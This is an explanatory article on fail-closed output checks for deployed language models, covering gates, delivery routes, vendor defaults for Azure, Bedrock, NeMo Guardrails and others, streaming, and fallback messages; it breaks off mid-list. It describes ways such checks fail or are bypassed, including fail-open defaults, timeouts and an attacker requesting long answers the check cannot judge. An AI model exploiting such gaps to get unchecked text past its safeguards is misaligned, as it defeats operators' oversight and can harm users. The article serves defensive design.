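# Fail-closed output checks for language models: keeping unreviewed text from users

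## What a fail-closed output check promises

A language model is a program that generates text in response to text. Companies and public bodies use such models in chat windows and help desks, and many add an output check, a component that evaluates the model's text before anyone reads it. The check is fail-closed if the system withholds text unless the check has finished and passed it. Such a system promises that users see no unreviewed text and that the text they do see is acceptable. Whether the promise holds depends on both the check and the rest of the system around it.

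### The parts of a deployed system

Suppose a pharmacy chain runs an assistant on its website. A customer, the user, types a question. The application, which is the ordinary software behind the website, adds its own instructions to the question and sends both to the model. The model then generates a reply. Everything the model generates counts as model text, including the reply, the title over the conversation, a summary stored for next time, any reasoning the application displays, and the contents of a tool call. A tool call is a request that the model writes to another program, such as a search engine or an email service.

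The model text then goes to the check, which compares it with a rule and returns a verdict of pass or fail. For example, the pharmacy's rule might be that no text may state a dose. The check could be a pattern matcher that looks for a number followed by "mg", a classifier (a model trained to sort text into categories), or a second language model with the rule in its instructions. The gate then releases or withholds the text based on the verdict. When it withholds the text, the customer sees a fallback reply, a fixed message that the pharmacy's staff approved in advance. The last part is the reader, who is usually the user but could also be someone else, such as a pharmacist who opens the stored summary the next morning.

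A delivery route is any sequence of components through which model text can reach a reader, and one application may have a dozen. Coverage is the share of those routes that pass through the gate, and it is complete when all of them do. Unreleased text is any text the gate has not let through, whether it was never checked, is still being checked, or failed the check.

A check can run without a gate, though the two are easy to confuse because they often sit in the same few lines of code. OpenAI's *Tripwires*, part of the documentation for its library of checks for developers, describes how a check that detects a violation triggers a "tripwire", which blocks by default. A developer can suppress the tripwire and handle violations in their own code. The check still runs as before, but whether the text is stopped depends on the developer's code.

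### Safeguards that resemble an output check

An input check examines what the user typed, and an output check examines the model's answer. GOV.UK Chat, the British government's chatbot, has both, and its documentation, *GOV.UK Chat Guardrails* (last updated in April 2026), describes them separately. The input check looks for jailbreak attempts, in which a user tries to talk the model out of its restrictions. The output check looks in the finished answer for content the government wants to exclude, including personal information, advice on anything illegal and political rhetoric. It is another call to a language model, which returns either an all-clear or the numbers of the rules the answer broke. An input check cannot replace an output check, because a harmless question can lead to a harmful answer.

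Models also refuse some requests because their developers trained them to. To a user, a refusal can look the same as a fallback reply. Jha (2025), a moderator on Microsoft's support forum, answered a customer who had switched off the content filters on an OpenAI model and still received an apology instead of an answer. Jha thought the model itself had probably refused. Such a refusal is text generated by the model. It involves no verdict or gate, and the model is not guaranteed to refuse the next time.

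A check that runs after text is displayed can't keep that text from the user. Portkey, a company whose software sits between applications and models, documents a mode that forwards the entire reply to the application, then checks the full text and sends the result as one extra piece. An application that shows text as it arrives has already shown the whole reply by then. OpenAI's *Streaming vs Blocking* describes a default in which every check finishes before any output appears, so the user has to wait. Streaming, which sends the reply in chunks while the model is still writing, is faster but less safe.

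### Failing closed and failing open

An output check can break like any other software, and the gate must then act without a verdict. An electric lock has the same problem in a power cut, when a fail-closed lock stays shut and a fail-open lock releases. If the pharmacy's check runs on a separate server and that server stops responding, a fail-closed gate sends the fallback reply. A fail-open gate sends the model's text unchecked, and the customer has no way to tell that the check was skipped.

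Fail-open behaviour is often a deliberate choice. MITRE's *CWE-636*, an entry in a public catalogue of software weaknesses, attributes it to the wish to "fail functional", which keeps a product running and its support costs low. One of its examples is a network switch that broadcasts traffic to every connected machine, including an eavesdropper's, once its address table overflows.

The term "fail-safe" is misleading here. OpenAI's library has two modes for a check that cannot run, for instance because its configuration names an invalid model. The default mode, which OpenAI labels "Fail-Safe", reports that no tripwire went off and carries on. The strict mode, labelled "Fail-Secure", raises an error. Mend's *Error handling*, which documents a similar toolkit, also uses "Fail-safe" for the mode that carries on. In computer security, "fail-safe defaults" has meant nearly the reverse since the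 1970s. What counts as safe depends on whom one has in mind. Cryptosmith's *Security Design Principles* illustrates the older sense with a shop's emergency exit, which outsiders can never use to get in, whereas a fire officer cares that the same door always opens from the inside. "Fail-closed" and "fail-open" are better terms because they describe what happens to the text.

### The reference monitor and two principles from 1975

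The idea of a component that nothing can bypass is half a century old. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) reported the conclusions of a panel advising the US Air Force, which wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. The panel assumed that some legitimate user would be malicious. It proposed a reference monitor, which checks every attempt by a user or program to reach a file, a device or another program against a list of what that user may do.

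Anderson required the mechanism that does the comparing to be tamper-proof, to be invoked every time, and to be "small enough to be subject to analysis and tests" whose completeness someone can assure. Without the third requirement, nobody can know that the first two hold. The report applied all three to a Honeywell computer of the day. Its hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory, but most of the operating system ran with that confinement suspended, even when acting for a user, so the mechanism was not always invoked. Treating the operating system itself as the mechanism would have failed the third requirement, because at 200,000 to 300,000 instructions it was far too big to verify.

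Three years later, Saltzer and Schroeder (1975), in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, listed eight design principles, two of which bear on output checks. The principle of fail-safe defaults reads: "Base access decisions on permission rather than exclusion." They credited it to E. Glaser, who had suggested it in 1965 and later chaired Anderson's panel. They argued that a faulty mechanism that grants permission explicitly tends to refuse too much, which people soon report, while a faulty one that lists exclusions tends to let too much through, which can go unnoticed in normal use. The pharmacy would hear about a flood of fallback replies within the hour, but it might never hear about a week of unchecked answers if most of them were fine.

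The other principle is complete mediation: "Every access to every object must be checked for authority." Saltzer and Schroeder applied it to start-up, recovery, shutdown and maintenance as well as normal operation, and they were wary of systems that save time by remembering the result of an earlier check. In *A Contemporary Look at Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 Design Principles*, Smith (2012) found that some of the eight principles, such as least privilege (giving each program only the rights it needs), had become staples of security practice, while simplicity and complete mediation "have failed to thrive". A fail-closed output check relies on both simplicity and complete mediation.

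Unlike a reference monitor, which looks up its answer in a table that someone has filled in, an output check has to judge text that nobody has seen before, and it can judge wrongly. When the check is a language model, as in GOV.UK Chat, it is also too large to analyse completely, so it can't meet Anderson's third requirement. The gate still can, since it may need only a few lines of code, and this is a good practical reason to keep it separate from the check.

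### The five conditions

The promise that no unreviewed text reaches a user, and that what does reach them is acceptable, follows from five conditions:

1. ROUTES: every delivery route passes a gate.
2. CONNECTION: the check sees the whole text, and its verdict reaches the gate.
3. WITHHOLDING: the gate releases text only on a completed pass.
4. IDENTITY: the text delivered is the text that was checked, and nothing alters or replaces it after it goes to the check.
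5. ADEQUACY: text that passes is acceptable.

Any model text a reader sees came through a gate (ROUTES), and that gate had a completed pass (WITHHOLDING). The pass was the check's own verdict on the whole text (CONNECTION), and the text the reader sees is the text the check judged (IDENTITY). Together, these conditions establish the first half of the promise, that the reader sees nothing unreviewed. The second half, that the text is acceptable, also requires ADEQUACY, the condition that any text the check passes is acceptable.

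The promise covers every text on every occasion, so a single counterexample breaks it. Saltzer and Schroeder called preventing all unauthorised use "a negative kind of requirement", and thought it hard to prove because one has to show that one has anticipated every threat. The pharmacy example can provide a counterexample for each condition.

The gate can withhold only text that is sent through it. Suppose an application asks the model for a title for each conversation and prints it in the side menu without sending it through the gate. A customer asks about warfarin, a blood thinner. The check fails the reply and the gate withholds it, but the menu shows "Warfarin: 5 mg daily". The check and the gate both worked, and the rule would have caught the title if the application had sent it through them. Real products have similar gaps. In June 2025, Microsoft's documentation for its Azure service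 described a filter that judged both prompts and replies but did not apply to audio models such as Whisper, which turns speech into text.

The gate must act on a verdict that covers all of the text it releases. Suppose the pharmacy sends titles through the gate too, but the check reads only the first 2,000 characters. If a long reply ends with a dose beyond that limit, the check passes the part it read and the gate releases the whole reply, including the unread dose. Losing a verdict on its way to the gate would not cause this harm, because a gate that requires a pass withholds the text when none arrives. A misdirected verdict could, because if the gate receives the pass for another customer's greeting, it releases the dose even though the check rejected it.

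**WITHHOLDING.** This time the check receives the full reply, runs out of memory and sends the gate an error message instead of a verdict. The programmer wrote the gate to stop text only on a fail, so the dose goes out. The route was guarded and the check's message arrived, but the gate had the wrong rule for releasing text. Arcjet, which sells checks to developers, warns its customers about the same fault on the input side. A direct call to its check on a user's text fails open, so "an ALLOW isn't proof that the rules ran".

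**IDENTITY.** The application stores each reply under a number, and its components pass that number to one another instead of the text. While the check is reading reply 4471, the customer presses a button to regenerate the answer, and a new version overwrites the old one. The check finishes reading the old version and passes it. The gate then releases the new version, which includes a dose, because reply 4471 has a completed pass. The 1975 warning about remembered results applies here, because the system applied a sound pass to a different text from the one checked.

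A fail-closed check can still let harmful text through if its rule is inadequate. Suppose a pharmacy customer on warfarin is having a tooth pulled on Friday, and the model's reply advises her to stop taking the drug until then, which could lead to a stroke. The pharmacy's staff wrote a rule about doses because doses were the danger they had thought of. The reply goes through the gate, where the check examines all of it and correctly passes it under the rule because it contains no dose. The customer receives it unaltered. Changing how the gate is connected to the model would not have prevented this.

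## What happens when the check gives no verdict

The WITHHOLDING condition requires the gate to release text only on a completed pass. This is easy to meet while the check works, but harder when the gate holds a finished reply and the check has returned nothing usable, as when the pharmacy's check sent an error message.

### How verdicts go missing

Many checks run as separate services, which can be slow, unreachable or broken. A fault in one checking service can leave several products without verdicts at once. In *Handling "Error 300001"*, a post on the user forum of the software company ServiceNow, Velayutha reported repeated log entries reading "Now LLM Guardian call not successful" from three features, which answered questions, wrote up resolved cases and summarised incidents.

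Overload is more likely when the check and the model share a supplier. *Handling OpenAI Rate Limits within the GOV.UK Chat Application* (2024) discusses this problem. The Government Digital Service, the British government unit that builds GOV.UK Chat, wrote it during development, when its supplier, OpenAI, capped the number of model calls per minute. If writing a reply takes one call and checking it takes another, both count towards the same limit, so checks are most likely to return no verdict when the chatbot is busiest.

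Some checks finish but return an answer the gate can't read. *CrewAI Guardrails output issue*, a report by a developer using the CrewAI toolkit, describes a checking model that should have returned a record with two fields, "valid" and "feedback". It returned "valid": true with extra characters after the record, and the program rejected the whole answer as malformed. The program was right to reject it, even though a person reading the log would call it a pass, because text after a verdict may qualify the verdict.

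The check may also never have started. *Guardrail Behavior*, API7's documentation for its AISIX gateway, describes how this can happen. A gateway is a program that sits between applications and models. An operator defines a check and then attaches it to some of the traffic. A check with no attachment inspects nothing, and the gateway logs only a single warning, so deleting the last attachment switches the check off without causing an error. The German company Aleph Alpha guards against a related mistake in its own software. The software accepts checks at only two points, "input" and "output", and refuses to load a policy that names any other point. More generally, a gate can keep its own list of required checks and withhold text when one of them is absent.

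| What went wrong | The gate's action | What should follow |
|---|---|---|
| Timeout: no answer within the time limit | Withhold | Ignore a verdict that arrives after the fallback reply has gone out |
| Network or login error | Withhold | Retry a network error once; alert staff to a login error, which a retry won't cure |
| Unreadable answer | Withhold | Ask the check once more; never guess what it meant |
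| Unknown value, such as "REVIEW" where the gate expects pass or fail | Withhold | Alert staff, since someone has probably updated the check and not the gate |
| Crash | Withhold | Retry on another machine; keep any text that crashes the check twice for engineers to study |
| Overload | Withhold | Wait before retrying, because immediate retries add to the load |
| Check never started | Withhold every reply | Stop the application from starting until the check runs |

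The gate takes the same action in every row, so it doesn't need to identify the fault. Only the people and programs that repair the fault need that information. Using one action keeps the gate's code short and also covers kinds of failure that nobody has thought of.

### The gate in a few lines

The following pseudocode meets the condition. The fallback reply is the starting value, and only one line can replace it.

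```
function deliver(text):
    reply = FALLBACK
    try:
        verdict = check(text, time_limit = 10 seconds)
        if verdict is exactly PASS:
            reply = text
    on any error:
        record(error)
    send(reply)
```

If the check times out, crashes or refuses the login, the program jumps to the error branch with `reply` still set to the fallback. If the check returns "REVIEW", an empty answer or a malformed record, the result doesn't match PASS, so `reply` keeps the fallback. A reviewer only needs to examine the line that sets `reply` to the model's text and work out how the program could reach it.

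The next version is more common. It looks about as careful as the first, and it even records its errors.

```
function deliver(text):
    try:
        verdict = check(text, time_limit = 10 seconds)
        if verdict is FAIL:
            send(FALLBACK)
            return
    on any error:
        record(error)
    send(text)
```

This code releases text by default. If the check times out, the error branch records the timeout, and the last line then sends the unchecked text. An unknown value leads to the same line because it isn't FAIL. Programmers write code like this to keep the product running, and in most software they are right to. For example, a web shop should still take orders when its recommendation panel is down. An output check also looks like a secondary feature to anyone who hasn't read the promise made about it.

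Neither version helps if the program running the gate crashes partway through. The user then receives neither the model's text nor the fallback reply, and sees an empty window. The web page or app should therefore store its own copy of the fallback reply and show it if nothing arrives within a set time.

### Two designs that withhold on error

*PolicyGuard* (Park, Kim and Shim, 2026) describes a fail-closed check for companies whose programmers use AI coding assistants. It screens prompts rather than replies, to stop passwords and confidential data from reaching the assistant, but the same logic applies to output checks. A language model reads the prompt alongside a plain-text policy and returns a decision to allow, block or review. PolicyGuard blocks the prompt if no answer comes within the time limit (10 seconds by default), if the answer is not valid JSON (a standard format for structured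 data), if the call fails, or if the decision is an unrecognised word. Park and colleagues reason that inconveniencing a developer by wrongly blocking a prompt is better than leaking a password, which cannot be undone.

In Park and colleagues' final test of 927 prompts, the checking model returned valid JSON for 834, or 89.9 per cent. Under the strict rule, PolicyGuard would have blocked the other 93 whatever they contained. Park and colleagues instead used "fallback extraction" to recover decisions from the malformed answers, and the system wrongly stopped only 17 of the 559 harmless prompts, about 3 per cent. If the malformed answers were spread evenly across the prompts, strict blocking would have stopped roughly 56 harmless prompts solely because the checking model's answers were malformed.

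Extracting a verdict from a malformed answer is risky only when the verdict is a pass. A program that searches the answer for the word "ALLOW" will also find it in "I would not ALLOW this". The gate can accept a malformed fail, since the text stays withheld either way, but it should require a pass to be well formed. Another remedy is to use a different checking model. Under the same policy, Claude Haiku 4.5 returned valid JSON every time, but it caught 86.4 per cent of the sensitive prompts, against 96.5 per cent for the main model.

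The second design, from *Language Model Security Modules* (Zhang, Ruan and colleagues, 2026), must handle a check that can fail to run without producing an error. The check uses a small classifier, which can learn to recognise harmful content in the model's activations, the large sets of internal numbers the model computes as it writes each token (a word or part of a word). But the software that runs models at high speed takes shortcuts, and a shortcut can skip the step that reads the activations. The classifier would then report nothing, and a badly designed system could treat the missing result as a finding that the text is harmless.

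Zhang and colleagues guard against this by requiring proof that the reading took place. The code that copies the activations also writes down the number of the current step. The evaluation compares that number with the one it expects, and a mismatch means the copy didn't run. When a reply is complete, the system assigns one of three outcomes:

- "Execution failed" means that a required observation or evaluation is missing.
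- "Not reached" means that the reply ended before the point at which the evaluation was due.
- "Completed" means that everything the policy asked for took place.

A single release gate holds the whole reply until the check ends. If the check fails to complete, the gate sends a fixed refusal; otherwise, it follows the policy's decision. The system also won't start in a configuration it can't observe properly.

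To test this, Zhang and colleagues removed the copying step after startup for 384 requests and dropped one observation from each of 32 more. All 416 users would have received only the fixed refusal. The system also refused to start in all 11 unsupported configurations they tried. The designers chose and injected these faults themselves, and the design assumes that nobody has tampered with the serving software. Even so, the tests cover the case an ordinary error handler misses, where the check hasn't run and no error has occurred.

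A reply that ends before its evaluation has the outcome "not reached" and needs a separate decision. One policy that Zhang and colleagues tested evaluates a reply only once, at token 64, so it never evaluates a 40-token reply. The operator must declare in advance whether the gate denies such replies or allows them and records the missed evaluation. The operator also declares what happens to tokens after the checkpoint, which would be the last 936 in a 1,000-token reply.

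If the declaration is "allow", the gate releases text that no evaluation covers, and WITHHOLDING does not hold for that text. Unlike an accidental gap, this declared exception has known limits and someone responsible for it, and for short replies it leaves a record. It can still do harm, because "Take 5 mg of warfarin daily" fits into 64 tokens. An operator who allows unevaluated text can't promise that users see only reviewed text. Zhang and colleagues offer an alternative schedule that evaluates after every token but uses more compute.

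### GOV.UK Chat, a public service checked by a model

GOV.UK Chat's output check is another call to a language model, so it can fail to return a verdict in any of the ways in the table. DSIT's *GOV.UK Chat*, an official record published in October 2025 by the department responsible for the chatbot, says that an answer goes to the user only once the checks have passed it, which is the right principle. The trial it describes had at most 2,000 users. By May 2026, according to Government Digital Service's *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026), the team was opening the chatbot to everyone with the GOV.UK app. At that scale, a one-in-a-thousand failure happens routinely.

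When the checking model returns something other than a valid verdict, the way the code reads that output determines whether the chatbot's answer is withheld. *GOV.UK Chat Guardrails* specifies two forms of verdict, "False | None" for the all-clear and, for example, "True | 3, 4" for broken rules. The documentation doesn't specify what the application does with anything else. If the model returns "I am unable to assess this text", a gate that only looks for "True" at the start will release the answer, while a gate that requires exactly "False | None" will withhold it, as the department's commitment requires.

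The format also makes a programming mistake easy. In Ruby, the application's language, any text counts as true in a condition, even text that reads "False | None". The gate therefore has to compare the verdict's exact wording.

Government Digital Service's *Output guardrails* (2024) records that the team chose one call covering all the rules over a separate call for each, because a single call was faster, cheaper and less likely to hit rate limits. The team accepted that a complex prompt might fail. Using fewer calls also leaves fewer chances to lose a verdict. If five separate calls each fail 0.1 per cent of the time, independently, and the gate requires all five, about 0.5 per cent of replies will lack a complete verdict.

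### What commercial filters do by default

A company that buys its check also buys somebody else's decision about what happens when the check is down. Vendors have decided differently.

Microsoft's filter for OpenAI models on Azure fails open. As of April 2026, Microsoft's *Content filtering overview* stated that if the filter is down or too slow, "your request still completes without content filtering". The application receives the model's text with status code 200, the standard web code for a successful request. The only indication of the failure is an error object in the `content_filter_results` field, with the message "The contents are not filtered".

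An application that checks only the status code will treat an unfiltered reply as a normal one. Also checking why the model stopped writing may not help, since Microsoft gives an example in which an unfiltered reply has an ordinary stop reason. The documentation advises developers to check for the error object. But in the same documentation, a reply that passed every filter includes no moderation details, so a gate built on that advice has to infer a pass from the absence of an error. WITHHOLDING requires a positive sign that the check finished. A company that needs such a sign should add its own check that returns an explicit pass.

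Before version 0.11.0, API7's AISIX gateway let requests through by default when a check relied on an outside service that was unreachable. It now blocks both requests and replies by default. Operators can still set it to fail open when availability matters more than enforcement. When the gateway blocks a reply it couldn't check, the application receives an error that identifies the cause. When it fails open, it normally writes the reason for the bypass into its usage records.

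| Product | Default when the check can't finish | How to change it | What the application receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Azure OpenAI content filter | Delivers the text unfiltered | The application must look for the error and withhold the text itself | Status 200, the text, and an error object |
| AISIX output checks | Withholds the text | `output_fail_open`, or `fail_open` for the built-in keyword and personal-data checks | An error with a tag for the cause |
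| LiteLLM, simple policy | Blocks on any failure | A pipeline with a chosen action at each step | A blocked request |
| OpenAI's library of checks | Carries on as if it had found no violation | The strict "Fail-Secure" mode | An error, in strict mode only |

The row for LiteLLM, another gateway, comes from its *Policy Flow Builder*. AISIX can call Amazon Bedrock Guardrails or Microsoft's Azure AI Content Safety as outside services, and when one of them is down, the setting in AISIX, rather than the check's vendor, determines what happens to the text. A company could therefore have a Microsoft filter that fails open inside Azure and a Microsoft check that fails closed behind its gateway.

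Upgrades can change both a setting's default and what it controls. In earlier versions of AISIX, `fail_open` had no effect on the built-in keyword and personal-data checks, since these run inside the gateway and can't lose a connection. The setting now also governs content that the gateway can't read. If an operator switched it on in an earlier version and forgot about it, those checks will let unreadable content through after an upgrade, even though the configuration hasn't changed. API7 advises operators to review these settings before they upgrade.

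A usage record that shows no bypass doesn't prove that every check finished. For some kinds of traffic, including batch job results, AISIX replaces any bytes it can't decode, scans what remains and delivers the result. It records no bypass, even when the operator has set it to fail closed. API7 documents this behavior, but an operator who relies only on the usage records wouldn't find it.

### What failing closed costs

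If a service produces a million replies a day and gets no verdict for 0.1 per cent of them, it can fail closed and withhold those 1,000 replies, or fail open and deliver them unchecked. Suppose that one reply in a thousand breaks a rule. If the same rate holds for the unchecked replies, about one of the 1,000 is bad, and failing closed withholds 999 acceptable replies to block it.

That estimate assumes that every reply is equally likely to lose its verdict, which is doubtful. Long replies take longer to check, so their checks time out more often. Unusual characters, mixed languages and quoted code are more likely to cause parsing errors, and a checking model is more likely to give a rambling answer when a reply is hard to judge. These same replies may well break the rules more often than short, simple ones. The relevant figure is the share of rule-breaking replies among those without a verdict,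 which can be far higher than the share among all replies.

The next table uses the same totals as the first estimate, 1,000 rule-breaking replies and 1,000 lost verdicts, but concentrates both in the longest 1 per cent of replies. The split is invented for illustration.

| | Replies | Break a rule | No verdict | Bad replies delivered if the gate fails open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long replies | 10,000 | 500 | 900 | 45 |
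| All others | 990,000 | 500 | 100 | about 0.05 |

Of the 900 long replies without a verdict, 5 per cent break a rule, which makes 45 bad replies a day instead of one. An attacker who learns that the check gives no verdict on very long answers can raise that number by asking for them, and a gate that fails open will deliver them unchecked. A fail-closed gate will send the attacker a fallback reply instead.

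Clustering also makes failing closed worse for users. In the example, 9 per cent of long replies never arrive, and a user whose question needs a long answer may ask three times and get the fallback each time. Failures cluster in time as well. Spread over a day, a failure rate of 0.1 per cent affects scattered replies, but an outage of just under a minute and a half withholds the same number and affects everyone who uses the service in that interval. An outage of an hour withholds more than 40,000 replies.

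The 0.1 per cent figure depends on how long the team chooses to let the gate wait. In tests by Park and colleagues, half of the verdicts came within 0.67 seconds, but the slowest 5 per cent took 2.4 seconds or more. If a team with a similar check cut the time limit to two seconds to make its service feel quicker, it would lose more than 5 per cent of verdicts. At a million replies a day, users would get over 50,000 fallback replies.

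### The case for failing open, and the alternatives

The argument for failing open starts from the fact that most withheld replies would have been harmless and many would have been useful. A person who gets no answer still needs one, and she may turn to a worse source or do nothing when she should have acted. Park and colleagues could treat a wrongly blocked prompt as an inconvenience because their users were programmers who could rephrase it. For a benefits claimant with a deadline that night, it could be more serious. On this view, a brief lapse in checking does less harm than an outage, particularly when the model is itself trained to refuse harmful requests.

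The argument for sending replies without a verdict is sound for some checks, such as one that enforces house style, because an hour of slightly off-brand replies is better than an hour of none. It is much weaker for a hard-safety rule, a prohibition that must hold in every reply, because the operator would be suspending the rule whenever the check failed, whether by accident or because of an attack. Operators also have more than these two options, and most practical ways to keep the service available involve reducing how often the check fails to return a verdict.

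A service can run a second check when the first gives no verdict. If the service produces a million replies a day and each check fails independently on 0.1 per cent of them, both fail on about one reply a day, so the service withholds one reply instead of 1,000. Real failures are rarely independent. If the second check fails on a tenth of the replies that the first failed on, perhaps because both use the same cloud provider or fail on the same long texts, the service still withholds 100 a day. That is a large improvement, but it depends on choosing a second check that is unlike the first.

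LiteLLM's pipelines can retry a check or hand over to another one. They need careful configuration because "the check failed" can mean either that the check broke or that it found a violation. Retrying after a breakdown is harmless, but retrying after a violation gives bad text another chance to pass. If a check wrongly passes a given bad reply one time in ten, at least one of three independent attempts will pass it 27 per cent of the time. A preview build of LiteLLM's documentation describes a separate setting for breakdowns, `on_error`, which covers timeouts, unreachable services and missing checks. A step can also have the action "allow", and a pipeline that ends in "allow" is fail-open even if it has three checks.

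A simpler backup avoids some shared causes of failure. The pharmacy could keep a pattern matcher on the same machine as the gate, so that a network fault can't cut it off. But a pass from the pattern matcher is less reliable than one from the main check, so someone has to decide before any outage which replies it is good enough for. It might be adequate for a reply about opening hours, but hardly for one about drug interactions.

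During an outage of the check, the pharmacy could limit its service according to risk. It could switch off the medicines assistant and keep the store finder, or answer common questions with text that its staff wrote and approved earlier. It should set these limits for each part of the service, because judging the risk of each reply would require a working check. If the store finder runs unchecked during the outage, the company's public promise should state that exception.

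### What the fallback reply has to do

Some users will get the fallback reply however well the system runs, so it should be designed for the person who would be harmed most by receiving it. For example, a man tells a pharmacy's chatbot that his father has taken his warfarin twice, is bleeding from the gums and is hard to wake. The model writes a reply telling him to call an ambulance, but the check times out, so the gate correctly withholds the reply. If the screen then shows "Something went wrong. Please try again", he may well do so, and each attempt adds to a delay that could kill his father.

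The gate can't identify emergencies because the component that could have interpreted the text has failed, so every fallback reply in such a service has to work for an emergency. The pharmacy's might read: "We can't show you an answer. If someone is seriously ill or may have taken too much medicine, call 999 now. Do not wait for this chat. For other questions about medicines, call our pharmacists on the number below, open 8am to 10pm." This makes clear that no answer is coming, so the user doesn't wait for one. It puts the urgent instruction before any apology and gives a way to reach a person, with opening hours. A night-time version should name a service that is open at night.

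The message shown to the user has to be true whatever the cause. "Your question broke our rules" would be false after a timeout, and it might shame someone out of asking for help. The Government Digital Service considered telling users which rule an answer had broken, but settled at first on a single general message. When the check gives no verdict, there is no broken rule to name, and naming the rule after a real violation could reveal what the withheld text contained. One message can cover both cases as long as the operator's records distinguish them. AISIX records the cause of an error in a separate label, since its main label is "blocked" for both outages and violations.

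The reply should also be in a language the user can read. In NDX's *Explore the chat*, a British government walkthrough of a demonstration contact-centre bot, a question in Spanish about parking permits produces a referral in Spanish. Staff should prepare translations of a fallback reply beforehand and let the application choose one by the user's language setting. If a model translates the reply on the spot, or adds a sympathetic sentence about the user's problem, it generates new text that can't be checked while the check is down.

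## Checking text while it is still being written

The gate described so far waits for a finished reply. When a service streams its replies, the gate has to release or withhold each chunk before the model has written the rest.

A wrong decision about a chunk is permanent. If the gate releases 40 chunks and the check finds a violation in the 41st, the gate can stop the stream, but the first 40 are already on the customer's screen. The application can erase them, but the customer may already have read them or taken a screenshot. Reports in January 2025 described the chatbot app of DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, showing answers and then removing them, too late to stop users from reading them.

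For a streamed reply, WITHHOLDING applies chunk by chunk. The gate may release a chunk only when the check has passed all the text up to the end of that chunk. The check must include earlier chunks because a violation can span two of them, as when one chunk ends in "5" and the next begins with "mg". If the check times out partway through, the gate releases no more text, for the same reasons that it withholds a finished reply without a verdict.

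### Four ways to time the check

Suppose the pharmacy's model writes 50 tokens a second, in sentences of 25 tokens, and each check takes 0.2 seconds regardless of how much text it reads. A 12-sentence reply has 300 tokens and takes six seconds to write. The rule forbids doses, and in one reply the model writes "5 mg" in the eighth sentence, where "mg" is token 190. The times below ignore network delays. They are for a reply that passes, except in the last column, which is for the reply with the dose.

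| Arrangement | First words appear | Last words appear | What the customer may have read when the check finds the dose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold the whole reply | 6.2 s | 6.2 s | Nothing |
| Hold each sentence | 0.7 s | 6.2 s | Seven sentences, all of which passed |
| Judge each token before sending it | 0.22 s | 6.2 s | Everything up to "5", but not "mg" |
| Send first, check each sentence afterwards | 0.02 s | 6 s | The dose, the rest of its sentence and ten more tokens |

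The first three arrangements finish at the same moment, so holding text back mainly delays when the customer can start reading. Holding back a sentence delays her start by 0.7 seconds and probably doesn't make her wait after that. At 250 words a minute, she needs more than four seconds to read a 25-token sentence, and a new one arrives every half second.

These figures assume that the model keeps writing while the check runs. If it pauses after each sentence for the check, every sentence takes 0.7 seconds and the reply takes 8.4 seconds. Checking every token is harder because a new one arrives every 0.02 seconds, so a 0.2-second check can keep up only if ten copies of it run at once. With one copy, the reply would take a minute. Token-by-token checking is practical only with a very fast check, and even then the customer sees all of a violation except the token that completes it, so she may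 still get all she needs from a fragment such as "Take 5".

Sending first is the fastest arrangement, but a reader can see every violation that the check finds. In the example, the dose has been on the screen for 0.4 seconds when the verdict arrives, and a check that waited for the end of the reply would find it after 2.4 seconds. Showing a violation briefly may be tolerable for a rule about house style, but it breaks the promise that users see no unreviewed text, because all text is unreviewed when it first appears.

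### What three vendors do by default

Azure, Amazon Bedrock and NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails all offer streaming with checks, and all three can either hold text or send it first.

Microsoft calls Azure's two modes Default and Asynchronous Filter. In Default mode, the service buffers text, filters it and returns it in chunks. The asynchronous mode has no buffer and adds no delay. Microsoft says that users receive segments of a stream until the filter detects forbidden content, and the last chunk then carries the stop reason `content_filter`. An application without streaming normally gets no text from a filtered reply, though in rare cases it gets part of a long one. A gate therefore can't treat the presence of text as a sign that the whole reply passed.

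AWS, Amazon's cloud company, makes a similar distinction in *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content* (2026), part of the documentation for its European Sovereign Cloud. In the default, synchronous mode, Bedrock buffers one or more chunks and applies the customer's policies before sending them. In asynchronous mode, it sends chunks as they become available and scans them in the background. AWS warns that these chunks may contain inappropriate content until the scan is complete, and that only later chunks are blocked. This mode also can't mask sensitive information, such as by replacing a phone number with a placeholder, because the user already has the number by the time the scan finds it.

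By default, NeMo Guardrails, a free library from the chip maker NVIDIA, streams tokens to users before running output checks on them. Developers can change this by turning off `stream_first`, a setting described in NVIDIA's *Output Rail Streaming Configuration*. The library raises an error if a developer has set up output checks and tries to stream without enabling streaming for them. Setting `enabled` to true clears the error, but `stream_first` stays on unless the developer also turns it off. The example in NVIDIA's own tutorial, which uses a content-safety model as the output check, also sets `stream_first` to true.

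| Product | Mode | Default? | When the text leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Azure | Default | Yes | After the filter has run on the buffered text |
| Azure | Asynchronous Filter | No | At once |
| Bedrock | Synchronous | Yes | After the policies have run on one or more buffered chunks |
| Bedrock | Asynchronous | No | At once; a violation blocks later chunks |
| NeMo Guardrails | `stream_first` on | Yes | Before the checks run on the chunk |
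| NeMo Guardrails | `stream_first` off | No | After the checks have run on the chunk |

Chunk size matters as much as the mode. NeMo's default chunk is 200 tokens, which the pharmacy's model needs four seconds to write, so the first verdict arrives after 4.2 seconds. By then the customer has 210 tokens on her screen if `stream_first` is on, and is still waiting for her first word if it is off. The developer can shorten the delay by choosing smaller chunks. According to AWS's *StreamingConfigurations* (2026), Bedrock checks the output of its agents, which are models that carry out tasks with tools, every 50 characters by default, and a longer interval means larger chunks and fewer calls to the check. Fifty characters is about half a sentence, too little to judge unless the check also receives the preceding text.

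Developers have a reason to leave the safer mode, because buffered text arrives in visible chunks. AI SDK's *Azure OpenAI Slow to Stream*, a troubleshooting page for a popular programming toolkit, passes on a fix reported by users, switching the filter from Default to Asynchronous. In *GPT4o Hangs after first chunk*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a programmer who had made the switch wrote that replies now came at "lightning speed". A developer who treats the delay as a performance bug can therefore let unchecked text reach users without ever having decided to allow it. An operator who has promised that users won't see unchecked text should test for this setting whenever the application starts.

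### Reading each character once

A check on a stream has to judge each new chunk together with everything before it. The obvious method is to rescan the whole reply whenever a chunk arrives, which gives the right answer but rereads the same text many times. For a reply of 16,384 characters in 64-character chunks, the check runs 256 times and reads about 2.1 million characters, more than 128 times the length of the reply. In *Withholding the Completing Chunk*, Frost (2026) set out to build a check that reads each character once and makes the same decision as a full rescan after every chunk.

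Frost's check looks for patterns in pairs, which he calls families. A reply breaks the rule when both patterns of one family have matched somewhere in the text so far. For the pharmacy, one pattern might be the word "warfarin" and the other a number followed by "mg". The gate then follows a fixed release contract:

1. If the stream is already blocked, release nothing.
2. Otherwise, add the new chunk to the text so far.
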